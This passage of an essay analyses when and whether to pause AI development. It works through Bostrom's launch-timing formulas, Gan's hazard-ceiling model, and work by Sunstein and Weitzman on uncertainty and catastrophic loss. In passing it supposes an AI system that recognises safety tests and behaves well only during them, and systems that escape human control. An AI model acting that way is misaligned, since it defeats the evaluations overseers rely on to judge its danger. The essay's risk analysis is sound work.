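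Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things being equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. He then adds a moral premise, prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. He thinks this premise favours speed because the worse off have less to lose from a gamble on AI and more to gain, and many cannot wait for better odds. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, which might give poor people a reason to wait, and answers that people in those countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

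The argument depends on who counts as worst off. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, the old get priority. If they are those who will have the shortest lives in total, the result in rich countries is similar, because today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune and living well beyond it adds little. On that view the young get priority, because a catastrophe could deprive them of the normal lifespan the old have already had. The best date for superintelligence is then considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view, suggesting that extra years seem worthless at 80 mainly because people now spend them ill and lonely, which AI might change.

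That is a reasonable answer to the full cup view. A bigger weakness is that Bostrom doesn't discuss who would benefit first, beyond noting that citizens of the leading country might gain more. New treatments usually reach poor patients years after rich ones. If the same happened with treatments from superintelligence, developing it faster would help rich old people first, while poor people would share the danger from the start.

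Hansson's objection to adding up costs and benefits applies here too. Conventional risk analysis, he notes, accepts an option if its total benefits outweigh its total risks, whoever gets them. Ethical review of clinical trials is stricter and asks whether the benefits to each participant outweigh the risks to that same participant. By the stricter standard, a hurried launch is wrong because its risks to the 20-year-old outweigh its benefits to them. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery, but a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a developer who launches superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, many of them healthy.

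The same standard also rules out the pause, because the pause fails the 85-year-old. Someone who wants to allow the pause and forbid the launch needs a further premise, such as Stephen John's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. As with the drug lag, that view supports a pause less than it seems to, because a government that forbids the work is preventing help, not just failing to provide it.

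Requiring consent from everyone a risk affects would be too strict, because it would forbid driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. A more workable rule would require whoever imposes a risk to be able to justify it to the people exposed, through a public decision and a fair share of the gains. So far, few people on either side of the question have had a say. In 2026, for example, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. The French nuclear workers were at least paid for the risk they accepted. No one could be compensated after an extinction, but a government that pauses AI could spend more on treating the old and sick while they wait.

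### Small known harms and large speculative ones

Some critics of AI policy say that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms, such as biased decisions and chatbots that mislead vulnerable people. Others say that frequent small scandals keep governments from preparing for a disaster. Either can happen, depending on the circumstances.

Speculative harms displace known ones when a huge number of possible deaths makes up for a lack of evidence. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, which outweighs a known harm that kills 5,000 people. At one in ten million, the expected deaths fall to 820, and the known harm is larger. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the ranking depends on a guess. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, warned officials against becoming obsessed with extreme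 risks, because the less likely the events they consider, the more scenarios they can imagine. Some precautionary rules make the problem worse. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved results suggesting that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to combine with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

When officials wait for a record of past cases, they focus on known harms and neglect speculative ones. Wiener called this the "tragedy of the uncommons". He argued that availability makes people worry about dangers that have been in the news, but leads them to neglect extremely rare catastrophes, because no earlier event has frightened them. His other reasons included that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, that politicians get no quick reward for prevention, and that a disaster might destroy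 the institutions responsible for it. Sunstein, despite his doubts about precaution, agreed that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense, and gave terrorism as an example.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, some of whom read headlines about AI destroying humanity. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments do not show how regulators and funders divide a fixed budget, where attention to one risk is more likely to crowd out attention to another.

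The conflict is also smaller than it looks when one measure serves both purposes. Testing by outsiders before release can catch both a model that gives dangerous medical advice and one that attacks computers without being told to. Where the measures do compete, an analyst can ask how much the guess about the rare event would have to change to reverse the ranking. If a tenfold change is enough, as it is here, spending a little on better evidence may do more good than either measure.

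### Narrower restrictions

Weighing the two sides may be most useful when it leads to a better option. Suppose, with invented figures, that a broad pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but causes 6.2 million deaths through delay. A narrower halt that covers only the most dangerous kinds of training causes a tenth as many deaths. It misses some dangerous work, so it lowers the chance by only 0.07 points.

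| Option | Expected lives saved | Lives lost through delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pause | 8.2 million | 6.2 million | +2.0 million |
| Narrow halt | 5.7 million | 0.6 million | +5.1 million |
| Narrow halt with extra safety testing, which lowers the chance by 0.11 points | 9.0 million | 0.6 million | +8.4 million |

The narrow halt has the better balance of risks, but it is not risk-superior to the broad pause because it protects less against catastrophe. Only the narrow halt with extra testing is better than the broad pause on both risks. Someone who distrusts the estimate of 6.2 million could prefer the broad pause to the narrow halt without extra testing, but would have little reason to prefer it to the halt with extra testing.

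The draft treaty's computing limit would already leave software like Transpara alone. Governments could go further and let vetted hospitals or defenders use a restricted model before the public does. Wiener recommends a similar method for drugs and vehicles, in which regulators give a limited group access first, watch what happens and then widen access. This requires monitoring, and it creates difficulties for companies that invest based on the current rules. It is also less suited to extreme global risks, because regulators can learn from a chatbot's bad advice to a few hundred patients but, as Wiener says, cannot wait for a global catastrophe and then do better next time. Staged access would not protect against a system that escaped control during training.

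How narrow a restriction on AI can be depends on whether developers can separate a dangerous ability from useful ones. Knowledge of how viruses infect cells, for example, helps both vaccine designers and attackers. An evaluator could measure the overlap by giving one team of biologists a full model and a similar team a model without the restricted knowledge, then comparing how much ordinary research each team finishes and how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for weapon design. If removing the knowledge hardly slows the research but stops progress on the stand-in, a narrow rule can keep most of the benefits. If it slows both equally, the government still has to decide how much medical progress to give up for added safety.

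## Working out how long to wait

The worked example assumed a one-year pause, though a government or company can choose the length. A longer wait gives safety researchers more time, but more people die before any cure arrives. Bostrom built a series of models of this choice. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive now. An impersonal view would also count people who might exist later.

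### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never build it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the gap between the world's life expectancy at birth (73) and its median age (just over 30). If a launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. Writing x for the chance of that, launching raises life expectancy when

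(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

The hazards m₀ and m₁ are the chances per year that a living person will die, m₀ before a launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good life is before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life after launch were also twice as good.

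Launching now can be better than never launching and still be worse than waiting. A launch today with a 90% chance of killing everyone gives people an average of 140 more years of life, compared with 40 if there is no launch. Waiting 20 years for the risk to fall to 10% gives about 780, even though two in five people would die during the wait at the death rate Bostrom assumes.

### The best date

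To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk of a launch at a steady rate r. If the risk today is p₀, then after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The average remaining life of people alive today, if the launch comes after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of ordinary years that people live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

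The best date comes from asking what one more year of waiting does to someone still alive, when the risk of launching stands at p. The person gets an ordinary year of life. The risk falls by r × p, and each percentage point is worth 14 years. But the person may die before the launch, with probability m₀, and lose the (1 − p) chance of a long life. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

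r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If r is 0.1 a year, p* is 0.0243 ÷ 0.125, or about 19%. With a starting risk of 50%, another year of waiting at first removes about 5 points of risk, while the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. At 19%, the reduction and the loss are both about 2 points. Getting from 50% to 19% takes ln(p₀/p*) ÷ r, or about 9.5 years.

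Waiting that long raises the average remaining life from 700 years to about 900. About 21% of people die before the launch, and another 15% die in a launch that goes wrong. The other 64% reach the long life, compared with 50% if the launch were immediate.

Bostrom gives 9.4 years for the same case. His figure differs slightly because he defines progress as a 10% fall each year, which corresponds to r = 0.105. The formula reproduces his other results except one. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls 1% a year, he prints 14.3 years, the same as for a risk that starts at 80%, but his own formula gives 31.4. The table uses the corrected figure.

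| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits come with slow or moderate safety progress and a high starting risk. Fast progress soon removes the danger, so the wait is short. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and under the formula it is often best to launch at once, even at a risk of 50%. The model is therefore often a poor basis for a long pause for someone who believes that safety research is nearly useless.

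### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. He adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which reduces the value of a successful launch. The launch risk becomes (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r + 0.03), and the wait gets longer. Next he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which shortens the wait.

He also drops the assumption that every additional year is worth the same, using a standard formula from economics in which a life with twice as many discounted years counts as about 1.7 times as valuable. That figure is based on studies of health choices, and using it makes the model's results more cautious.

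The table adds these changes one after another, for a launch whose risk starts at 50%.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life afterwards is twice as good | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| And each additional year is worth less | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

When the risk falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait stays between about seven and eleven years. When it falls by 1%, the recommendation ranges from launching today to waiting for a generation, depending on which reasonable assumptions are made about the value of time. Bostrom is right that most of his adjustments don't change the general pattern, but that pattern gives little guidance to an official who thinks safety research is slow.

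Making life after a launch even better has a limited effect on how long to wait. Once that life is good enough, the decision depends on the chance of living to see it, and no further improvement makes an immediate launch best when the risk is high and falling fast. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls 10% a year, launching is never best while the risk is above about 34%, however good the result.

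### A short pause once the system exists

In the models so far, researchers make steady progress. Bostrom thinks they will learn fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with their work. In his main scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. The total reduction is 30% after 0.3 years, 48% after 1.3 years and 60% after 6.3 years.

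With all the adjustments above, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom tried eight scenarios with seven starting risks each, and found that some pause was best in 44 of the 56 cases. In 32 of those 44, the best pause lasted exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. His result that a pause should last "months or a small number of years" therefore depends heavily on his guess about when the easy discoveries run out, and no one has data on that.

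In Bostrom's model, people can also choose how quickly to build the system. Suppose it would normally take five years, the starting risk is 20%, and research before it is built cuts the risk by 10% a year. The best plan is then to build the system immediately and launch it 1.3 years later, 3.7 years ahead of the normal date. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks that in practice people have more control over the pause before launch than over when the system first becomes possible, which depends on technical difficulty and competition.

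Death rates may also change while people wait. If a treatment for ageing arrived before launch and cut death rates to the level he expects after a successful one, the best pause in the main scenario with a 50% starting risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. A restriction that exempts medical AI therefore makes a long wait easier to justify, because fewer people lose treatments and those who wait are less likely to die.

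Safety tests let developers decide when to launch based on evidence instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, developers don't know which of the seven starting risks is correct, and they run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5% or 80%, an average of 42.5%. If it passes one test, there is about an 83% chance that its risk is 5%, and the average risk falls to 18%. If it fails, the average rises to about 76%. The test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, because both systems usually pass.

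Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario it delays the average launch from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, which is still better for people who may die waiting. The overall gains are small, at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumed weak and infrequent tests. He also assumed that dangerous systems fail tests more often. But a system that recognised a test and behaved well during it would pass however dangerous it was, and each pass would make developers more confident without justification.

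### How the answer depends on the inputs

Bostrom's appendix sets the mortality hazard m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because people have 40 years left to live on average. But the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.76% of the population. Most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. A constant hazard applies the same risk at every age, so it puts too many deaths in the early years. Over ten years, 22% of people die in the model, compared with about 7% at today's rate.

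This matters because a pause would happen in the early years. The launch condition still holds when the hazard changes over time, as long as m₀ is the death rate at the moment of launch among people alive today. With a death rate of 0.76%, the launch risk falls from 19% to 6.4% and the wait grows from 9.5 years to nearly 21. That overestimates the wait, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise. If the rate had reached 1% by launch, the launch risk would be 8.4% and the wait about 18 years. So a more realistic death rate nearly doubles the wait in this case.

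An average also hides the conflict between old and young, which the formula can express in years of waiting. The 85-year-old in the earlier example would accept a launch almost at once, at a risk of just under 50%. The 20-year-old would want to wait about 28 years if their yearly risk of dying had reached 0.4% by then.

The 1,400-year figure matters little unless the gain from a launch is modest. If a successful launch gave a million years, the launch risk would rise only from 19.4% to 20%. If a successful launch had an even chance of giving 1,400 years and otherwise left people with their usual 40, the launch risk would fall to 18.9%. With 60 years after a launch instead of 1,400, people should wait about 20 years.

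Bostrom treats immediate death as the worst result of a failed launch. Some critics think a failure could be worse, for example if a small group used AI to control everyone else permanently. If a failure counted as minus 1,400 years, as bad as a success is good, the launch risk would halve to 9.7% and the wait would be about 16 years.

Another objection is that officials would never launch, because each year they would redo the calculation with that year's newborns included, find that people still had about 40 years left, and postpone again. But the risk would fall each year while the launch threshold stayed the same, so the remaining wait would shrink. Counting newborns keeps the population young, which lowers the threshold, and with today's death rate the wait would end after about 21 years. Officials who kept postponing for the human reasons Bostrom describes, like his hesitant swimmer,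 would no longer be following the model.

The remaining input is r, how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. No one has measured it, and the calculated wait changes more with r than with anything else in the model.

### Whose interests count

The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's attitude abhorrent, though he counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his views on AI. He objects first that the paper excludes future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says he left the impersonal view for later and that his results do not imply any policy. Häggström finds this evasive because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions he chose to publish first.

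His second complaint is that Bostrom adds up years of good life, while many people also care about their descendants or about humanity continuing. Häggström guesses, without survey evidence, that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject the question, and few would answer 20% or even 1%. But the curvature in Bostrom's model comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, so it cannot show what people think of a thousand-year life either.

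Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person an earlier one for a parent's. Häggström replies that the comparison covers only people alive today. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban.

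Bostrom has told other critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view on its own, and that he studied it as one part of a more complicated position. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Both points are fair defences of the exercise, but the waiting times are still unsuitable for a decision, because most people's concerns lie somewhere between the two views and even a small concern for later generations changes the answer a good deal. In the case with a 9.5-year wait, people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations would wait about 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 7%.

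The harshest objection starts from one of Bostrom's footnotes, where the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the simplest model favors a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people if the other 3% live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Nearly everyone would call that monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, it is better than Bostrom's gamble, which has a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

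Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He said his later models account for some of what it leaves out. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology develop, and that people who care about equality may object to a few surviving at the expense of the rest.

The first reply is right about the 97% figure but does not remove the problem. With the curvature from his later models, and treating 40 and 1,400 years as certain lengths of life, the highest acceptable risk falls only to 93%. When the risk starts at 50% and falls 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic waiting model is still when the risk is 32%. The appeal to equality explains why someone might prefer a shared gamble to a lottery with certain deaths, but it doesn't show that either is acceptable.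 Averaging over lives cannot produce a rule that nobody may impose a one-in-three chance of death on everyone else, so anyone who accepts such a rule has to add it as a separate limit on risk.

### A limit on risk and a deadline

Gan builds a limit of this kind into an economic model. Gan spreads the danger over the 18 months of full-speed development the model covers, whereas Bostrom puts it all at the moment of launch. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the danger comes from two sources.

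State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up every month the model stays in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Step hazard depends on how far ability advances, not how fast. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so step hazard stays the same and state hazard grows. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard keeps building up.

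The probability that an event happens within a given period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards over that period. A hazard of 1% a month sums to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. A sum of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

In Gan's model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard at close to the 1% that the AI Futures Project has suggested. It also promises to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan asks whether the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

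If researchers had learned nothing, the strongest model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. Gan assumes that a company using all its computing power for safety needs 2.9 months per halving, so 5.8 halvings would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

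To show that the promises can be kept, Gan describes a plan called learn-then-replay. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats the full-speed schedule. Because its stock of chips has grown by then, the schedule uses only a small part of it, and the rest can go to more safety research. The research productivity this plan needs is at most 1.21 times the 57% minimum, or about 70% of the assumed value.

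At that level of productivity, and with all the spare computing power in safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The ceiling of 1% a month would by itself allow a probability of up to 26% over 30 months. Customers lose all the value of the company's services over the first two years, but only 13% over five years. The five-year loss is small because, in the model, growth in computing power alone doubles the value of services every year, so the first 30 months make up only about 15% of the total. If research is as productive as assumed, the version of the plan with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning and loses 4.1% of the value.

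Gan acknowledges that the main figures behind these results are the AI Futures Project's judgments. They include the 75% risk at full speed, the 18 months and the year that a rival would need, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to them. The drop to 8% therefore depends on the group being right, and it is not evidence that such a plan would work. The plan also has the company serve no customers for two and a half years, and a real company would struggle to pay for its chips.

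The AI Futures Project has also proposed rules that limit how companies use their computing power. One reserves at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Another requires a company to use a nine-month-old model for its AI research. Rules like these fix when new abilities arrive, so the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling on risk lets the delay vary instead, but it requires outside assessors to estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to do.

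### Learning early or late

Bostrom would build the system quickly and pause before launching it, because researchers learn most from the finished system. Gan's company instead does much of its safety research at the start. Gan agrees that later research may be more productive and that lessons from weak models may be less useful for strong ones, but a late pause cannot undo a month in which the company already exceeded the ceiling.

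The disagreement is mostly about when a system becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's models, a system carries no risk while it is being built or kept in a laboratory, so there is no reason to go slowly before launch. The attack on Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a system can cause harm before its launch, which is a reason against rushing to build one.

Gan and Bostrom also differ over how fast the danger falls. Gan assumes it halves every 2.9 months, a fall of 94% a year. In Bostrom's middle case it falls 10% a year, so halving takes 6.6 years, about 27 times as long. With Gan's rate and the AI Futures Project's 75%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 19 months, not much longer than Gan's 12-month delay. With the 10% rate instead, it gives more than 13 years. A year of safety research is therefore easy to defend if the research works as quickly as Gan assumes, but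 it would leave most of the danger in place if it works at Bostrom's middle rate.

### When a pause raises the risk

In Gan's two-hazard model, a pause can do harm even without a rival. Each month of pausing adds a month of state hazard from the models already in use, while safety research during that month lowers the hazard of everything that follows. The pause helps only if the research lowers later hazard by more than the pause adds.

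Suppose, with invented figures, that the future hazard totals 0.50 and that existing models add 0.02 for each month of waiting. If a month of research cuts the future hazard by 10%, or 0.05, a one-month pause lowers the total hazard by 0.03. If the research cuts it by only 2%, or 0.01, the pause raises the total by 0.01. A pause is therefore most likely to backfire when research is slow, when existing models are dangerous, or when little of the danger lies ahead.

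The case for a pause also depends on how the company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project lists one option in which all computing power goes to serving customers. Without safety research, that pause only postpones the step hazard and adds state hazard. A company that used the same chips for safety research would have a much better case. In either case, a rival can reverse the result by overtaking the company, since Gan's deadline assumes that a delay of up to a year does not let this happen.

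### Other economic models of timing

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. It should stop when growth no longer makes up for the risk, which depends on how quickly additional income loses its value. In one example, AI adds 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, and a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption. If each doubling of income is worth the same, a common assumption, the society should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, it should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, which fits Bostrom's results.

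Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances. Richer societies spend more on safety, so growth shortens the period in which people can build dangerous technology but cannot yet afford enough protection. In 2026, he and Philip Trammell separated risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with progress, much like state and step hazard. Faster progress reduces the first kind because people spend less time exposed. It doesn't reduce the second unless it leads to more spending on safety, and it does harm if it leaves researchers less time.

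*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligent system against other threats that it could help prevent, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in safety no longer exceeds the yearly chance that one of these threats destroys civilisation. The model does not count individual deaths from old age, so the wait can be much longer. If the background risk were 0.1% a year and launch risk again fell from 50% at r = 0.1, the best time to launch would be after about 39 years, when launch risk had fallen to 1%.

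Binder also describes how publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. Suppose a company would launch at any risk below 20%, while humanity would do best to wait until it fell to 1%. If the technique cuts the risk from 25% to 15%, the company launches instead of waiting. This makes the world less safe only if, without the technique, regulators or further research would have brought the risk below 15% before the company launched.

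In these models the danger, or at least its probability, is known. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) instead study a society that learns how harmful a technology is while using it. They find that people should adopt it gradually at first and speed up as they learn. If the damage would be proportional to the gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that the regulator does not know how such learning will go. They find that a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee. A pause of fixed length, such as one year, cannot adapt in this way unless the rule specifies what evidence would shorten or extend it.

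## Low-probability, irreversible catastrophe

The models of timing all start from a probability of catastrophe, even if it is a guess, and several assume that people will notice mistakes and adjust. Both steps might fail for an AI catastrophe, because there are no recorded cases from which to estimate its probability and no one could correct the mistake afterwards. The loss could also outweigh everything else in the analysis. Each of these problems is a reason to doubt that weighing one risk against another still works.

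### When nobody knows the probability

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because the odds are known. Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the price of copper in twenty years. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defines uncertainty as a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and ignorance as one in which they cannot even list the outcomes.

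As one example, he asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. People can still name a number. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that an interviewer could get a political scientist to give the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the answer.

Some economists deny that uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, though the dogs may have no idea what the odds are. Friedman's approach can still help an analyst question an official who rejects a pause. The official is acting as if the pause would reduce the risk by less than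 some amount, which the analyst can calculate and ask the official to defend. The calculation provides evidence only about the official's beliefs, not about AI.

Sunstein accepts that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often give a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%, without knowing where in that range the true probability falls. The situation gets closer to ordinary risk as the range narrows.

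One traditional shortcut is to treat every outcome as equally likely, which Sunstein calls arbitrary. If the possible outcomes are "extinction" and "no extinction", each gets 50%. Splitting the second into "mass unemployment", "permanent dictatorship" and "a good future" lowers the chance of extinction to 25% without any new evidence about AI.

Maximin does not use probabilities, so it appeals to people who fear a catastrophe they cannot quantify. The philosopher John Rawls defended it in his theory of justice, under conditions that Gardiner later adapted for the precautionary principle. Sunstein describes three cases in which eliminating the worst outcome is a mistake.

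A precaution against catastrophe may be too burdensome. A government that eliminated every worst case from pandemics might have to keep people at home indefinitely. A society facing 20 possible catastrophes, each expensive to prevent, could spend everything on the first and have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening. The precaution may also remove large benefits, or "miracles". Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

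In his third case, the precaution creates uncertain dangers of its own. Suppose that either advanced AI would escape human control, or someone is going to release an engineered plague that only advanced AI could stop.

| | AI would escape control | Only AI could stop a plague |
|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | Everyone dies | People survive |
| **Restrict** | People survive | Everyone dies |

The worst outcome is the same in both rows, so maximin gives no answer. Minimising regret doesn't help either, because both mistakes are equally bad. This is the paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle, even though the rule now covers only catastrophes. If the plague would kill 99% of people instead of everyone, maximin favours restricting AI, even if the plague is a thousand times as likely as the escape. To choose sensibly, the analyst needs at least a rough view of which column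 is more likely.

Maximin is more useful when only one option could end in catastrophe. Economists object that even then it makes sense only for someone infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under complete uncertainty, because it depends on people knowing the probabilities. The objection does hold when they know at least a range, since a regulator who knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05% should not give up everything to avoid it.

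He would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 means life or death, but not if it is trivial and the extra 5 in the best case matters a great deal. This comparison requires only a rough idea of the size of each outcome, not its probability.

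The severity of AI's worst case favours caution, but Rawls's case for maximin also depends on caring little about further gains. That condition tends to fail for the people who take the danger most seriously, because those who think AI could kill everyone usually think it could also cure most diseases. It fails less badly for a temporary restriction, which delays the gains for most people and denies them only to those who die before the gains arrive. Maximin is therefore a better argument for a pause than for a permanent ban.

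Sunstein ends with a judgment instead of a rule. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and if people take too many precautions, "so be it". That is harder to accept when the precautions might cause a catastrophe than when they only cost money. Sunstein describes his conclusion as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

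### When the loss outweighs everything else

Even with probabilities, one enormous loss can dominate a calculation. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, with climate change as his main example. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less, so the answer depends heavily on the chance that the future is very poor. Under his assumptions, the average value of that unit is

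E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy = ∞

Here y is future consumption on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is today's level and large negative numbers are disasters, and f(y) gives the probability of each level. η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption gains value as people get poorer, and β discounts the future. The total is infinite if f(y) has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of disasters falls only slowly as they get worse.

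Suppose η is 2, so that each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. After ten halvings, an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one halving, the chance of ten halvings is less than 1 in 10²², and such a disaster adds practically nothing to the average value of an extra unit. With a fat tail, the chance might be 1 in 10,000, and the disaster adds about 100. The chance of twenty halvings might be 1 in 160,000, and that disaster adds about 7 million. The total keeps growing as the analyst includes worse disasters.

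Weitzman expected fat tails because people have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary. They might underestimate the spread, and allowing for this raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to low consumption, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. He also pointed out that people do not spend without limit to avoid remote dangers, which the theorem would require them to do.

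The numbers above support him. After twenty halvings people would have a millionth of today's income, but they would have starved long before then. Weitzman recognised that the loss needs an upper limit, perhaps one that reflects what people pay to lower their own risk of death. If each death counts as $10 million, the death of all 8.2 billion people counts as $82 quadrillion, and removing a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth $82 billion. That is a lot for a small risk, but a government can compare it with other uses of the money. However, the result now depends on the limit, which is also a matter of judgment.

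The theorem is even less useful when both options could end in disaster. If the losses from proceeding with AI and from restricting it both have fat tails, both expected losses are infinite and the difference between them is undefined.

A related argument does not assume infinite losses. In a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops, the statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors distinguished harm that stays local from harm that spreads through a connected system and could end in ruin, an irrecoverable loss. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin, because small chances of it add up. A 0.1% yearly chance of ruin amounts to nearly 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. They also warned that a lack of observed harm does not show that there is no danger. On their account, genetically modified crops call for the precautionary principle,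 but nuclear power generally does not, because its accidents are local.

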